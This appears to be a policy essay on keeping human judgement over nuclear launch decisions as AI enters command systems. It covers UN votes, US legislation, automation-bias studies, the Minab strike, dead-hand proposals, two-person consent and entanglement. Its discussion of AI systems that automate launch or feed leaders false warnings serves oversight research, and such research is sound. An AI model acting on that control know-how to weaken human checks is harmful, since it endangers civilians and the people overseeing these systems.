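Five of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India, have clearly endorsed human control in some form. India told the Conference on Disarmament in 2026 that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions (Ballawar, 2026, *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*). The public positions of Russia, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are less clear.

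The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, demanded human control and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that their systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also put the subject on the following year's agenda. The Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that no nuclear-weapon state voted in favour. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) lists the eight opponents at the committee stage: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi. Britain and France opposed the text even though it quoted their own pledge.

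The clearest American explanation concerns a companion resolution on military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said it could lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier. Its objection to UN involvement would apply equally to the nuclear resolution, but it doesn't explain the British and French votes. Part of the explanation may be that the nuclear text covers whole systems. The text also opens by calling the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on deterrence have reason to resist.

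States without nuclear weapons have continued to press for human control. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the nuclear ban treaty called for it at a conference that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to Head Topics' *UN nuclear ban conference urges human control of weapons*.

### Legislation in the United States

Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 act protects the stage after the president has decided. It would help prevent software from launching a weapon by itself or accepting a forged order, but it does much less to prevent a false warning from persuading the president to give a genuine order.

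The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would categorically ban AI from the launch decision, an idea first proposed by a bipartisan group in Congress in 2023. The bill would also partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses without clearly defining it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

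These criteria come closer to requiring informed judgement than the international pledges do, although they apply to military AI and autonomous weapons in general. The committee left out a ban that Senator Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so AI could still shape the options a president chooses from. Enforcement is another weakness, since the committee would assign much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

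The committee approved the bill 18 to 9 in June 2026, after its House counterpart approved a separate version 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The two chambers then had to pass their bills and agree on a common text. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include AI safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, has described the act as "almost done". The ban remains a proposal until the president signs a final version that contains it.

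### Would a human in the loop be enough?

People who rely on human-in-the-loop pledges seldom explain why a human would be enough. Their reasoning presumably goes something like this:

1. No nuclear weapon is fired without a human order.
2. The person giving the order can reject what the software reports or recommends.
3. Someone who is free to reject a false output will nearly always recognise that it is false.
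4. AI errors will therefore almost never lead to a launch.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly secure for an American president. Premise 3 has some historical support, since Petrov and the officers at NORAD recognised false alarms. But they had outside information, and the NORAD officers in 1980 didn't have software to interpret the whole picture for them.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it, give much less support to premise 3. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and the researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect and that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out,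 while students without it missed only 3 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

These students could see an accurate, independent source of information on the same screen, which is more than most nuclear advisers would have, but many didn't use it. Giving a president access to raw data may therefore achieve very little unless someone is assigned to look at it.

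In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft-identification task, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. Knowing more about AI didn't steadily make people better at using it. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their ability also affected how much they trusted it.

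A short briefing on AI might backfire, since a little knowledge might turn a leader's healthy suspicion into misplaced trust. The study's participants were members of the public with little at stake, though, and trained officers might do better, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggests. But no experiment can reproduce the fear and pressure of a real nuclear alarm, which might make a leader either more suspicious of the machine or more dependent on it.

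People can also make the opposite mistake of disregarding correct data from a computer. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending toward them. Simply telling officers to distrust their software would make errors like this more likely.

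Even a careful human can only partly reduce the risk of an accidental launch. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that states might aim to keep that risk below 1 in 10 million a year. Suppose AI errors gave a leader a convincing but false case for launching once every 1,000 years. To meet the target, leaders would have to reject 9,999 out of every 10,000 such cases. If they rejected 99 out of 100, the risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, or 100 times the target. If they accepted false advice as often as the students did, it would be about 1 in 1,500 a year.

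The student figure almost certainly exaggerates how readily a president would start a nuclear war, but the calculation still shows what premise 3 must mean for the argument to work. A human who rejects 99 per cent of false cases cuts the risk by a factor of 100. The remaining reduction has to come from fewer false cases reaching the leader.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The February 2026 strike on the school in Minab challenges the view that human approval is enough. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation. According to those findings, an American Tomahawk missile hit the school during strikes on a neighbouring Iranian base that had once included the building. Officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

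Later reports suggest that the military had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems weren't connected. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence and that senior officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

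No public finding establishes that AI selected the school or caused the error. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in the wider campaign, US forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data and supports targeting decisions, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder reports that the system, which included Anthropic's Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, when the school was struck. That pace may have left people less time to check old intelligence, but this is speculation. More than 120 days after the strike, the Pentagon had still not formally released its findings (Associated Press, 2026).

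Whatever AI's role turns out to be, people had authority over the strike and could have refused to carry it out, but they did not exercise informed judgement. An AI system using the same outdated database could have made the same mistake, while one that searched for conflicting records might have found the analyst's note.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect because planners have longer to review most nuclear targets. But a president with only minutes to decide would see far less of the underlying evidence than the officers who prepared the Minab strike could have seen. The laws of war already required all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take them.

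### Turning control into procedures

A minimum time for deliberation would be the simplest addition. If a president were considering the first use of nuclear weapons in a conventional war, requiring at least an hour between the briefing and the order would usually do little harm. But that rule would be impossible to follow in a launch on warning, where even a ten-minute minimum would exceed the seven minutes in Blair's timeline. A government would have to either give up launching on warning or exempt it from the rule, even though that is the decision its leader would have the least time to think about.

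Waiting is useful only if new information arrives or someone checks the existing information. A president could spend an hour rereading the same AI summary, so it would be better to tie the waiting period to evidence. For example, the president would not order a launch until a warhead had exploded or a sensor whose data the AI had not processed had confirmed the attack. If the warning concerned an enemy's preparations, the president would wait until analysts had examined the original reports.

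Human control of a launch decision requires officers to consult evidence that AI did not produce. Before a nuclear option reached the president, they would have to identify the factual claims it depended on, look at original evidence for each one and record when someone had last checked it. If an option rested on five claims and each took ten minutes to check, five officers could check them all in ten minutes. They could check fixed targets in peacetime and leave only recent changes for the crisis. Minab suggests that a warning on a screen would be too weak, because a hurried official can dismiss it. The system should hold the option back until an officer has done the checks, and skipping any of them should require approval from a named senior officer.

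Evidence produced without AI is hard to define. An analyst may read a satellite photograph without help, but AI may have picked that photograph out of thousands. Excluding all evidence AI had processed would soon leave almost nothing. A workable rule would allow AI to find the photograph as long as a person interpreted the original and someone looked for contrary evidence that the search might have missed.

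Training could accustom officers to challenging AI outputs. Exercises would include some false outputs and some true ones that looked odd, so that nobody could pass by accepting or rejecting everything, and instructors would measure both kinds of error. An officer would have to catch 29 false outputs in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Demonstrating the 1-in-10,000 failure rate from the earlier calculation would take about 30,000 in a row. A president is unlikely to complete even the shorter test. Training can therefore reveal weak officers and bad displays, but it can't prove that a human check is reliable enough to stand alone.

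Recording dissent would help when an officer doubts an AI assessment but might keep quiet because everyone else on the call seems convinced. Anyone responsible for an assessment could enter a disagreement and a short reason, which the president would hear along with the recommendation. A dissent wouldn't block the order, whereas a rule requiring a second official's consent could. Reporting a dissent would take only seconds, but if there were too many routine objections, everyone would soon learn to ignore them.

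Some experimental evidence supports holding people to account in this way. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and her colleagues found that participants made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A nuclear command should therefore judge officers on what they checked as well as how fast they reported. Blair describes the firing of crews who were slow to cancel false alarms. Those firings gave later crews a good reason to accept whatever the screen showed.

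### Verification and speed

Saltini and Pan object that there is no simple way to verify a promise of human control. Foreign inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't easily tell whether an officer examines the evidence or just presses "accept", and a government could change the software after the inspectors left. A state that had automated part of its launch process would probably make the same public promise as one that hadn't, so adversaries have little reason to be reassured by a pledge alone.

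That is a serious problem for a treaty but a much smaller one for domestic reform. American officers who check AI outputs reduce the chance of an American mistake whatever Russia or China does. Congress can also demand test results and classified records that no foreign government would see. Reassuring other states may still be worth attempting, because Shanahan warns that even the perception that a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. Governments could publish their procedures, as the General Assembly urged, or let foreign officers watch an exercise in which staff reject a false output. A government could stage such an exercise, so it would be modest evidence at best.

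Saltini and Pan propose replacing rules about humans with a numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch. They would estimate the probability that each safeguard fails after an AI error and adjust the system until the total risk was low enough. This would show when a human check adds little protection. But Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the estimates would be very uncertain, and they would be no easier for an adversary to verify than the original pledge. Human-control rules are still useful because officers can follow them without knowing the exact risk.

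Military commanders are more likely to object that strict rules would slow a necessary response. In 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Kimball replies that the extra speed may endanger human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. The objection is most convincing if an enemy has already used one nuclear weapon and seems about to fire more from mobile launchers, because an hour's delay could then lead to many deaths. But misreading those launchers could also turn a limited nuclear war into a much larger one, which is a reason to use more people to do the checks quickly rather than skip them.

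Most urgent steps in a crisis don't need to wait for these checks, because commanders can reverse them if the warning proves false. These steps include sending bombers to safer airfields, moving the president and alerting missile-defence crews. The full procedure should apply to irreversible orders. Cancelling a delayed strike should be quicker than ordering one, but crews would still have to authenticate the cancellation because an enemy might forge it.

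## Who may order a launch, and when that power is delegated or automated

The checks described so far apply when the only person able to order a launch is alive and in contact with the forces. Governments also plan for that person being killed or cut off, and a false assessment can influence a launch decision under those plans too.

Under sole authority, one leader can order nuclear use without anyone else's consent. Devolution passes that power to a successor when the leader dies or can't act. With pre-delegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. With automated retaliation, a machine checks whether the conditions are met and sends the order itself.

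Leaving aside the crews who carry out an order, these arrangements differ in how many people must agree and when they decide.

| Arrangement | Who must agree at the time of launch | When they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consent by a second official | The leader and at least one other person | During the crisis |
| Sole authority | The leader | During the crisis |
| Devolution | The successor | During the crisis, after the loss of the leader |
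| Pre-delegation | One or more subordinates | The leader sets the conditions beforehand, and subordinates judge in the crisis whether they hold |
| Automated retaliation | Nobody | The leader sets both the conditions and the response beforehand |

### Where real systems fall on the scale

The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch began as a restraint on the armed forces. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017), the chairman traced it to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and later practice, which put nuclear weapons under political control so that no general or defence secretary could order their use. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Blair recalls that officials after the Truman years still worried about the military acting alone, so Cold War planners guarded against that and assumed the president would be sane.

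The United States has also used other arrangements in the table. The president has a line of successors, and presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Officials have occasionally tried to add an informal second check on the president. Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) recounts that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military leaders in 1974 not to carry out President Nixon's orders without consulting him. In January 2021 the Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, called General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with similar fears about President Trump. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block an order.

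Britain's letters to submarine commanders could belong in more than one row of the table. Each prime minister writes them by hand, and a commander may open one only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The contents are secret, but the choices reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, joining an ally's forces and using the commander's own judgement. If the letter orders retaliation, the prime minister has already decided, and the commander judges only whether Britain still has a government. Leaving the decision to the commander's judgement is full pre-delegation. In either case, the commander can spend days checking whether the government has survived, because the submarine is hidden.

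The Soviet Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, was only partly automated. In the early 1980s, Moscow had considered letting a computer alone order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership, according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, as summarised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Pairing AI and Nukes Will Lead Our Autonomous Doomsday*. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes the version that entered service. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. That officer could fire command missiles, which would broadcast launch codes to the surviving forces.

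Perimeter automated the transfer of launch authority and the transmission of the launch order, but an officer still decided whether to launch. The officer could refuse but had little information beyond the system's own readings. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved. Outsiders don't know whether software now makes the officer's decision.

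North Korea's law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces. It also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately", under a preset plan, if an attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would follow the plan without waiting for another order, which is pre-delegation. The law doesn't rule out an automated launch system, though there is no public evidence of one. The law's condition for a strike is also much looser than Perimeter's, because a command system can be in danger without any nuclear explosion. A conventional air raid near Kim's headquarters, or a mistaken report of one, might be enough.

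On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The crew had lost touch with Moscow, couldn't tell whether war had begun, and had a nuclear torpedo aboard. According to Vadim Orlov, a signals officer on the submarine, Captain Valentin Savitsky ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and the popular claim that three officers had to agree to a launch is also uncertain. Soviet captains were apparently supposed to wait for permission from Moscow, but no electronic lock enforced this, so in practice a few exhausted men controlled the torpedo.

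### What AI changes in each arrangement

If one person alone can order a launch, a false assessment or forged message has to deceive only that person. AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online. Devolving launch authority to a successor creates another opportunity for forgery, because the successor must first believe that the leader is dead, and the forces must believe that the successor now holds that authority.

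Pre-delegation increases the number of people who could launch by mistake. If a false but convincing assessment would lead any one decision-maker to launch 1 time in 100, the chance of a wrongful order under sole authority is 1 per cent. If ten submarine commanders all had permission to fire and received the false assessment, the chance that at least one would launch is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, assuming they judge independently. If they all relied on the same software, the chance might be closer to 1 per cent, but all ten could then fire together. An automated system would launch every time the false data met its conditions.

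Subordinates are also likely to have worse information than the leader, because they gain the authority to launch when communications fail. If an AI agent wrongly cut a link, an officer at the other end might conclude that the government was gone. British submarine commanders reportedly check whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air as one test of whether the government has survived. A cyber attack could take a station off the air, and someone with a voice generator could fake broadcasts from a station that had stopped transmitting.

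Delegation also has a benefit, because leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on warning. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* credits Perimeter with giving Soviet leaders this confidence, at least in theory. Perimeter also required an explosion, so a false radar track alone could not have met its conditions. The system may have made a mistaken launch less likely overall, but nobody can calculate this without knowing how reliable its sensors and officers were.

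### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for automation is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, by the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They argue that new weapons are leaving the president too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order. An enemy might then believe it could prevent retaliation, which would weaken deterrence. They therefore suggest that the United States may need AI that detects an attack, selects a response the president approved in advance and directs the forces to carry it out.

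Lowther and McGiffin's first premise is that hypersonic gliders, stealthy cruise missiles and Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo have transformed the threat. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replies that Russia's Avangard glider is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile over a long flight, and so gives leaders more warning. Poseidon can threaten ports, but not STRATCOM's headquarters, which is inland in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a danger, but he points out that they have been one for decades. The evidence supports the premise that a surprise attack could kill the president before an order went out, as it could have in the 1980s, but Lowther and McGiffin need a broader premise than that.

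They also assume that a slow decision could leave the country unable to retaliate. Since the submarines would survive, the danger is limited to losing its leaders and communications, as in the debate over launch on warning.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three other options. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike, for instance by moving land-based missiles onto roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place weapons near its adversaries, so that they too were short of time and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin find drawbacks in all three and say that choosing among them is not their main concern.

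Their main objection to absorbing an attack is that many Americans would die, and the leadership might die with them. But automation wouldn't save the people under the first warheads, because a faster reply can't stop missiles already in flight. It might destroy some weapons the enemy had held back, though a competent attacker would probably have moved or fired those. For the threat to the leadership, O'Brien lists cheaper remedies that all leave the decision with people: mobile command posts, duplicate communications, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, and British-style letters on submarines.

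The last premise is that a machine could recognise the attack. In the sequel, written five years later, Lowther and McGiffin describe how the system would work. A new president would go through a range of attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. After an alarm, manual mode would show the president the response chosen for the closest scenario. Automatic mode would detect incoming weapons, match them to the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and a human would step in if they didn't.

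The American system would automate launch on warning, retaliating against incoming weapons much earlier than Perimeter, which waited for explosions. It would require its algorithms to agree, but algorithms trained on the same simulations could still share an error. If disagreement returned the decision to a human, an enemy could stop the automatic response by confusing one algorithm, so retaliation would no longer be guaranteed. Letting the system ignore disagreement would prevent this but remove the safeguard.

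O'Brien thinks a crisis would make the machine's task even harder, because an adversary would flood its sensors with misleading data before a conventional war and start destroying them once the war began. The computer that Lowther and McGiffin mention, which mastered the board game Go, did not have this problem because, as O'Brien says, Go players always know where the stones are. A president would be most likely to switch on automatic mode in such a crisis, when the data would be least reliable.

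Lowther and McGiffin complain that presidents don't take part in nuclear exercises and would face their first alarm without practice. Having presidents rehearse and think through their responses in peacetime is worth keeping from the proposal, and it doesn't require an automatic mode or any AI. Even manual mode carries some risk, since a tired president might accept an old choice that didn't fit the new crisis just because it appeared on the screen under their name.

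### Automation as a threat

Lowther and McGiffin want automation for defence, but a government could also use it to coerce a rival, through what the economist Thomas Schelling called brinkmanship. In a game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel may win, because the other driver then knows the first cannot swerve. Similarly, a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, since carrying it out would invite destruction. Handing the decision to a machine can make the threat more believable, because the leader can no longer back down.

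Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version he keeps the final decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect such an attack. In both, British and American intelligence confirm that the order is real.

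The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024. For the second survey they removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the difference. They also put the second wording to 117 members of Parliament in October 2024, and each MP read both versions in random order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) give the MPs' results in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the study.

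| Automated threat compared with Putin deciding | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Apparently lower, but the difference could be chance | About 9 points lower |
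| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

Among MPs, automation made the threat more effective but not detectably more credible. The nine-point change is a net shift of about ten people, so the estimate is uncertain. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. Their later article for a general audience, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), says that automated threats were more credible but doesn't mention this difference between the public and MPs.

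The experiment gives some reason to think that automation could help an aggressor, but most of the effect came from making the nuclear threat explicit. Every respondent in the earlier version first read a vague warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear use. An explicit nuclear threat with Putin in control raised MPs' opposition to crossing the red line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automation added only another 0.18. For that small addition, a leader would have to accept the risk of a machine starting a nuclear war.

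Respondents also knew from intelligence agencies that the system was switched on, but a real adversary couldn't easily prove this. A secret off switch would restore most of the leader's control, and the target's suspicion that one existed would weaken the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge this uncertainty, but suggest that even a modest chance that the system is real could frighten the other side. If so, leaders may be tempted to bluff, which is dangerous if the target responds by preparing to destroy the system first.

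### Requiring a second person's consent

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose requiring two certifications for a presidential order to use nuclear weapons first. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general that it was legal, though either could name a deputy. The rule would give officers a firm legal basis for refusing a reckless order, where they now have to choose between obedience and insubordination. It would also help guard against false orders from hackers or a rogue aide. Now that software can imitate a president's voice, the defence secretary should confirm the order through a different channel from the one that carried it.

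The proposal covers first use but not retaliation. Betts and Waxman use this limit to answer the objection about speed, noting that the requirement "would not apply under conditions of enemy attack". The exemption leaves a serious gap for AI errors, because a false warning would make it appear that an enemy attack was under way. If the software showed 200 incoming missiles that didn't exist, the president's order would count as retaliation and nobody would have to certify it.

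Starting the exemption only after a confirmed nuclear explosion on American or allied territory would close the gap, because a launch on warning would then need a second person's consent. The objection about speed would apply again, but only to that case. This seems an acceptable drawback for a country with submarines at sea, though it would make a prompt launch of the silo missiles harder. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair praised the existing system for keeping launch authority out of military hands, but he also wanted changes that would protect presidents from hasty retaliation and prevent unprovoked first use.

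Another version would require two officials in the presidential line of succession to consent to any nuclear order, whether for first use or retaliation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* argues that the president couldn't fire these officials for refusing, unlike the defence secretary and attorney general. In response to fears of an attack on the leadership, it argues persuasively that if the government trusts its system to find a successor quickly after the president's death, it should trust the same system to find two people who can confirm an order. An attack that killed all three would still be a problem, so the rule would need to specify who could replace them and when one survivor could act alone.

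A second official, like a second launch officer, adds little protection if both people rely on the same information. If false evidence would persuade the president 1 time in 100, a second official who had heard the same AI-assisted briefing might agree half of those times, which would reduce the risk only to 1 in 200. The second official should therefore have separate staff who work from the original evidence. They would usually have time to do this in a first-use decision.

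Betts and Waxman expect a strong constitutional objection that such a law would interfere with the president's powers as commander in chief. They reply that certification helps ensure that the forces properly carry out the president's real commands. It also spares Congress from defining when a president may use nuclear weapons alone, because the attorney general would judge each case. The law-review article *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021) argues that nuclear rule-writing now has a stronger basis, partly because the international security environment has changed. A president could avoid the dispute by adopting the procedure voluntarily, but the next president could drop it.

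Some of the checking could happen in advance. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* recommends a full legal and policy review of every planned nuclear option, with approval by the defence secretary after consulting the secretary of state and others. The review would cover both first use and retaliation, and would take no time in a crisis. But it would only establish that an option was lawful in the circumstances its planners had imagined, so someone would still have to judge whether the actual circumstances matched.

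### Asking Congress

Congress has considered a stronger check on first use since at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright tried to bar presidents from using nuclear weapons without a declaration of war, as Whitlark (2019) notes in an essay urging caution about such laws. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have sponsored a similar bill in recent years. These bills cover only first use, so they have a stronger constitutional basis than a limit on retaliation would. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have long claimed the right to repel attacks.

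Blair told the Princeton magazine that the Markey–Lieu bill was a good step, but warned that a president could still make a terrible nuclear decision years into a war that Congress had declared. A declaration would therefore have to authorise nuclear use expressly, preferably for a limited time.

A congressional vote would be too slow if a president feared an enemy attack within hours, and a public debate could warn the enemy. But AI-assisted intelligence could also be badly wrong about an imminent attack, and Congress would need access to the original evidence to catch the mistake. In October 2002 Congress authorised war against Iraq after hundreds of members had heard much the same faulty intelligence about weapons of mass destruction. Involving so many people did very little to correct the error because they shared it. The second-official rule seems better suited to most crises, because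 one well-informed sceptic can work faster and in secret.

### Limiting pre-delegation and banning autonomous launch

Limits on pre-delegation could cover both first use and retaliation. The first-use problem arises when commanders in a conventional war control nuclear torpedoes or short-range missiles, as on B-59. Electronic locks that only the national leadership can open would prevent most of it. For retaliation, a leader could require subordinates to confirm a nuclear explosion independently of the warning system, and could make the permission expire after a few days unless renewed. This would help prevent officers from acting on emergency powers that leaders had forgotten to withdraw.

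A system meant to survive the leader's death would fail if its permission to launch expired because the leader was no longer alive to renew it. The permission should therefore stop expiring once an explosion has been confirmed. A government could also pass authority to a civilian successor before any military commander, or use Winnefeld's delayed order, which would stand if the president died and lapse if the warning proved false. These measures would suit states with hidden submarines but would be less useful to North Korea, whose leader has good reason to fear that a first strike would aim to kill him.

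A statutory ban on autonomous launch would also cover both cases. The bipartisan bill of 2023 would have denied federal money for launching nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The constitutional objection is weak here, because the ban would keep the decision with the president instead of dividing it. Giving up the speed of automation also appears to do little harm, since surviving officials can order a submarine launch hours later. The ban wouldn't bind Russia, but it would make it harder for an American president to turn to automation for leverage in a crisis, a temptation Schwartz and Horowitz identify.

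A law against automated launch should require a person to give the order after the event that prompts it, knowing what that event is. A law that merely forbade AI to make the decision might allow Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. They say their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority because the president would have chosen every response beforehand. Even the stricter law would allow a Perimeter-style system if an officer in a bunker gave the order, so the rules on pre-delegation would have to cover that officer.

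Congress would also have to decide whether one human order is enough for a whole campaign. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that a future president might approve a single option, after which autonomous systems already in the region would find and strike the targets without further approval. He said no American nuclear delivery system can do this now. McGuire was certain only that a human must make the first nuclear decision, and he expected leaders to delegate many later ones. He said he would probably accept a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, since they add little to what missiles and crewed aircraft can already do. The ban should apply to each nuclear weapon as well as to the opening order, because an approved war plan can become outdated within hours and a weapon that selects its own target could still carry it out.

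## Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces

A ban on autonomous launch covers only systems that a government recognises as nuclear. Much of the equipment used to make nuclear decisions also supports conventional operations, so an enemy may attack it, or engineers may add AI to it, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. Specialists call this overlap entanglement, and it takes four main forms.

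| What is shared | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | US satellites that detect nuclear missiles and also alert defences against conventional ones | An attack on missile defence weakens nuclear warning |
| Data networks | A processing centre that serves both conventional and nuclear commands | An error or intrusion spreads from one to the other |
| Weapons | Missiles and aircraft that can carry either kind of warhead | Neither side can be sure which kind it is facing or destroying |
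| Bases | Nuclear and conventional units at one airfield | A conventional raid destroys nuclear forces |

The Carnegie Endowment uses a broader definition that also covers conventional threats to purely nuclear equipment, such as a precision missile aimed at a nuclear command post.

Nuclear and conventional systems shared sites during the Cold War, as NSI (2021) notes in a paper for STRATCOM. But American early-warning satellites had only a nuclear role until the mid-1980s, according to an article quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain now has delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Williams (2024) reports in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies* that Russia and China are developing hypersonic gliders that can also carry either type.

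### How a conventional attack could look nuclear

The best-known account of the danger comes from James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* gives his example of a war in Europe, which runs as follows:

1. American early-warning satellites help missile defences in Europe intercept Russian conventional missiles.
2. Russia disables some of the satellites so that its missiles can get through.
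3. The United States loses part of its ability to detect a nuclear attack.
4. Washington can't see Russia's motive, and the same act would make sense as preparation for a nuclear strike.
5. Washington responds to the more frightening possibility with nuclear threats, a higher alert or even nuclear use.

In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning". The United States plans to reduce the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war, partly by destroying enemy weapons before they are fired. If its leaders expected to lose their sensors and communications, they might feel that they had to act while they still could. Acton calls this period the "damage-limitation window". He doubts that such an operation would work against Russia or China, but leaders might not know how badly it would fail. The more direct fear for China and Russia is that the United States could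 disarm them.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which in turn depends on what officials already believe. Suppose they think there is a 2 per cent chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike, and that Russia would disable the satellites in 90 per cent of such cases. If they think Russia would also disable them in 30 per cent of purely conventional campaigns, losing the satellites should raise their estimate of a nuclear strike to about 6 per cent. If they instead put the figure for conventional campaigns at 1 per cent, because nobody has told them about the satellites' role in missile defence, their estimate rises to about 65 per cent.

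The first remedy proposed in Acton's *For Better or For Worse* (2019) therefore costs very little. It would make a senior official responsible for teaching the armed forces about entanglement and for checking war plans and purchases for the risks it creates. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also put unilateral steps of this kind first.

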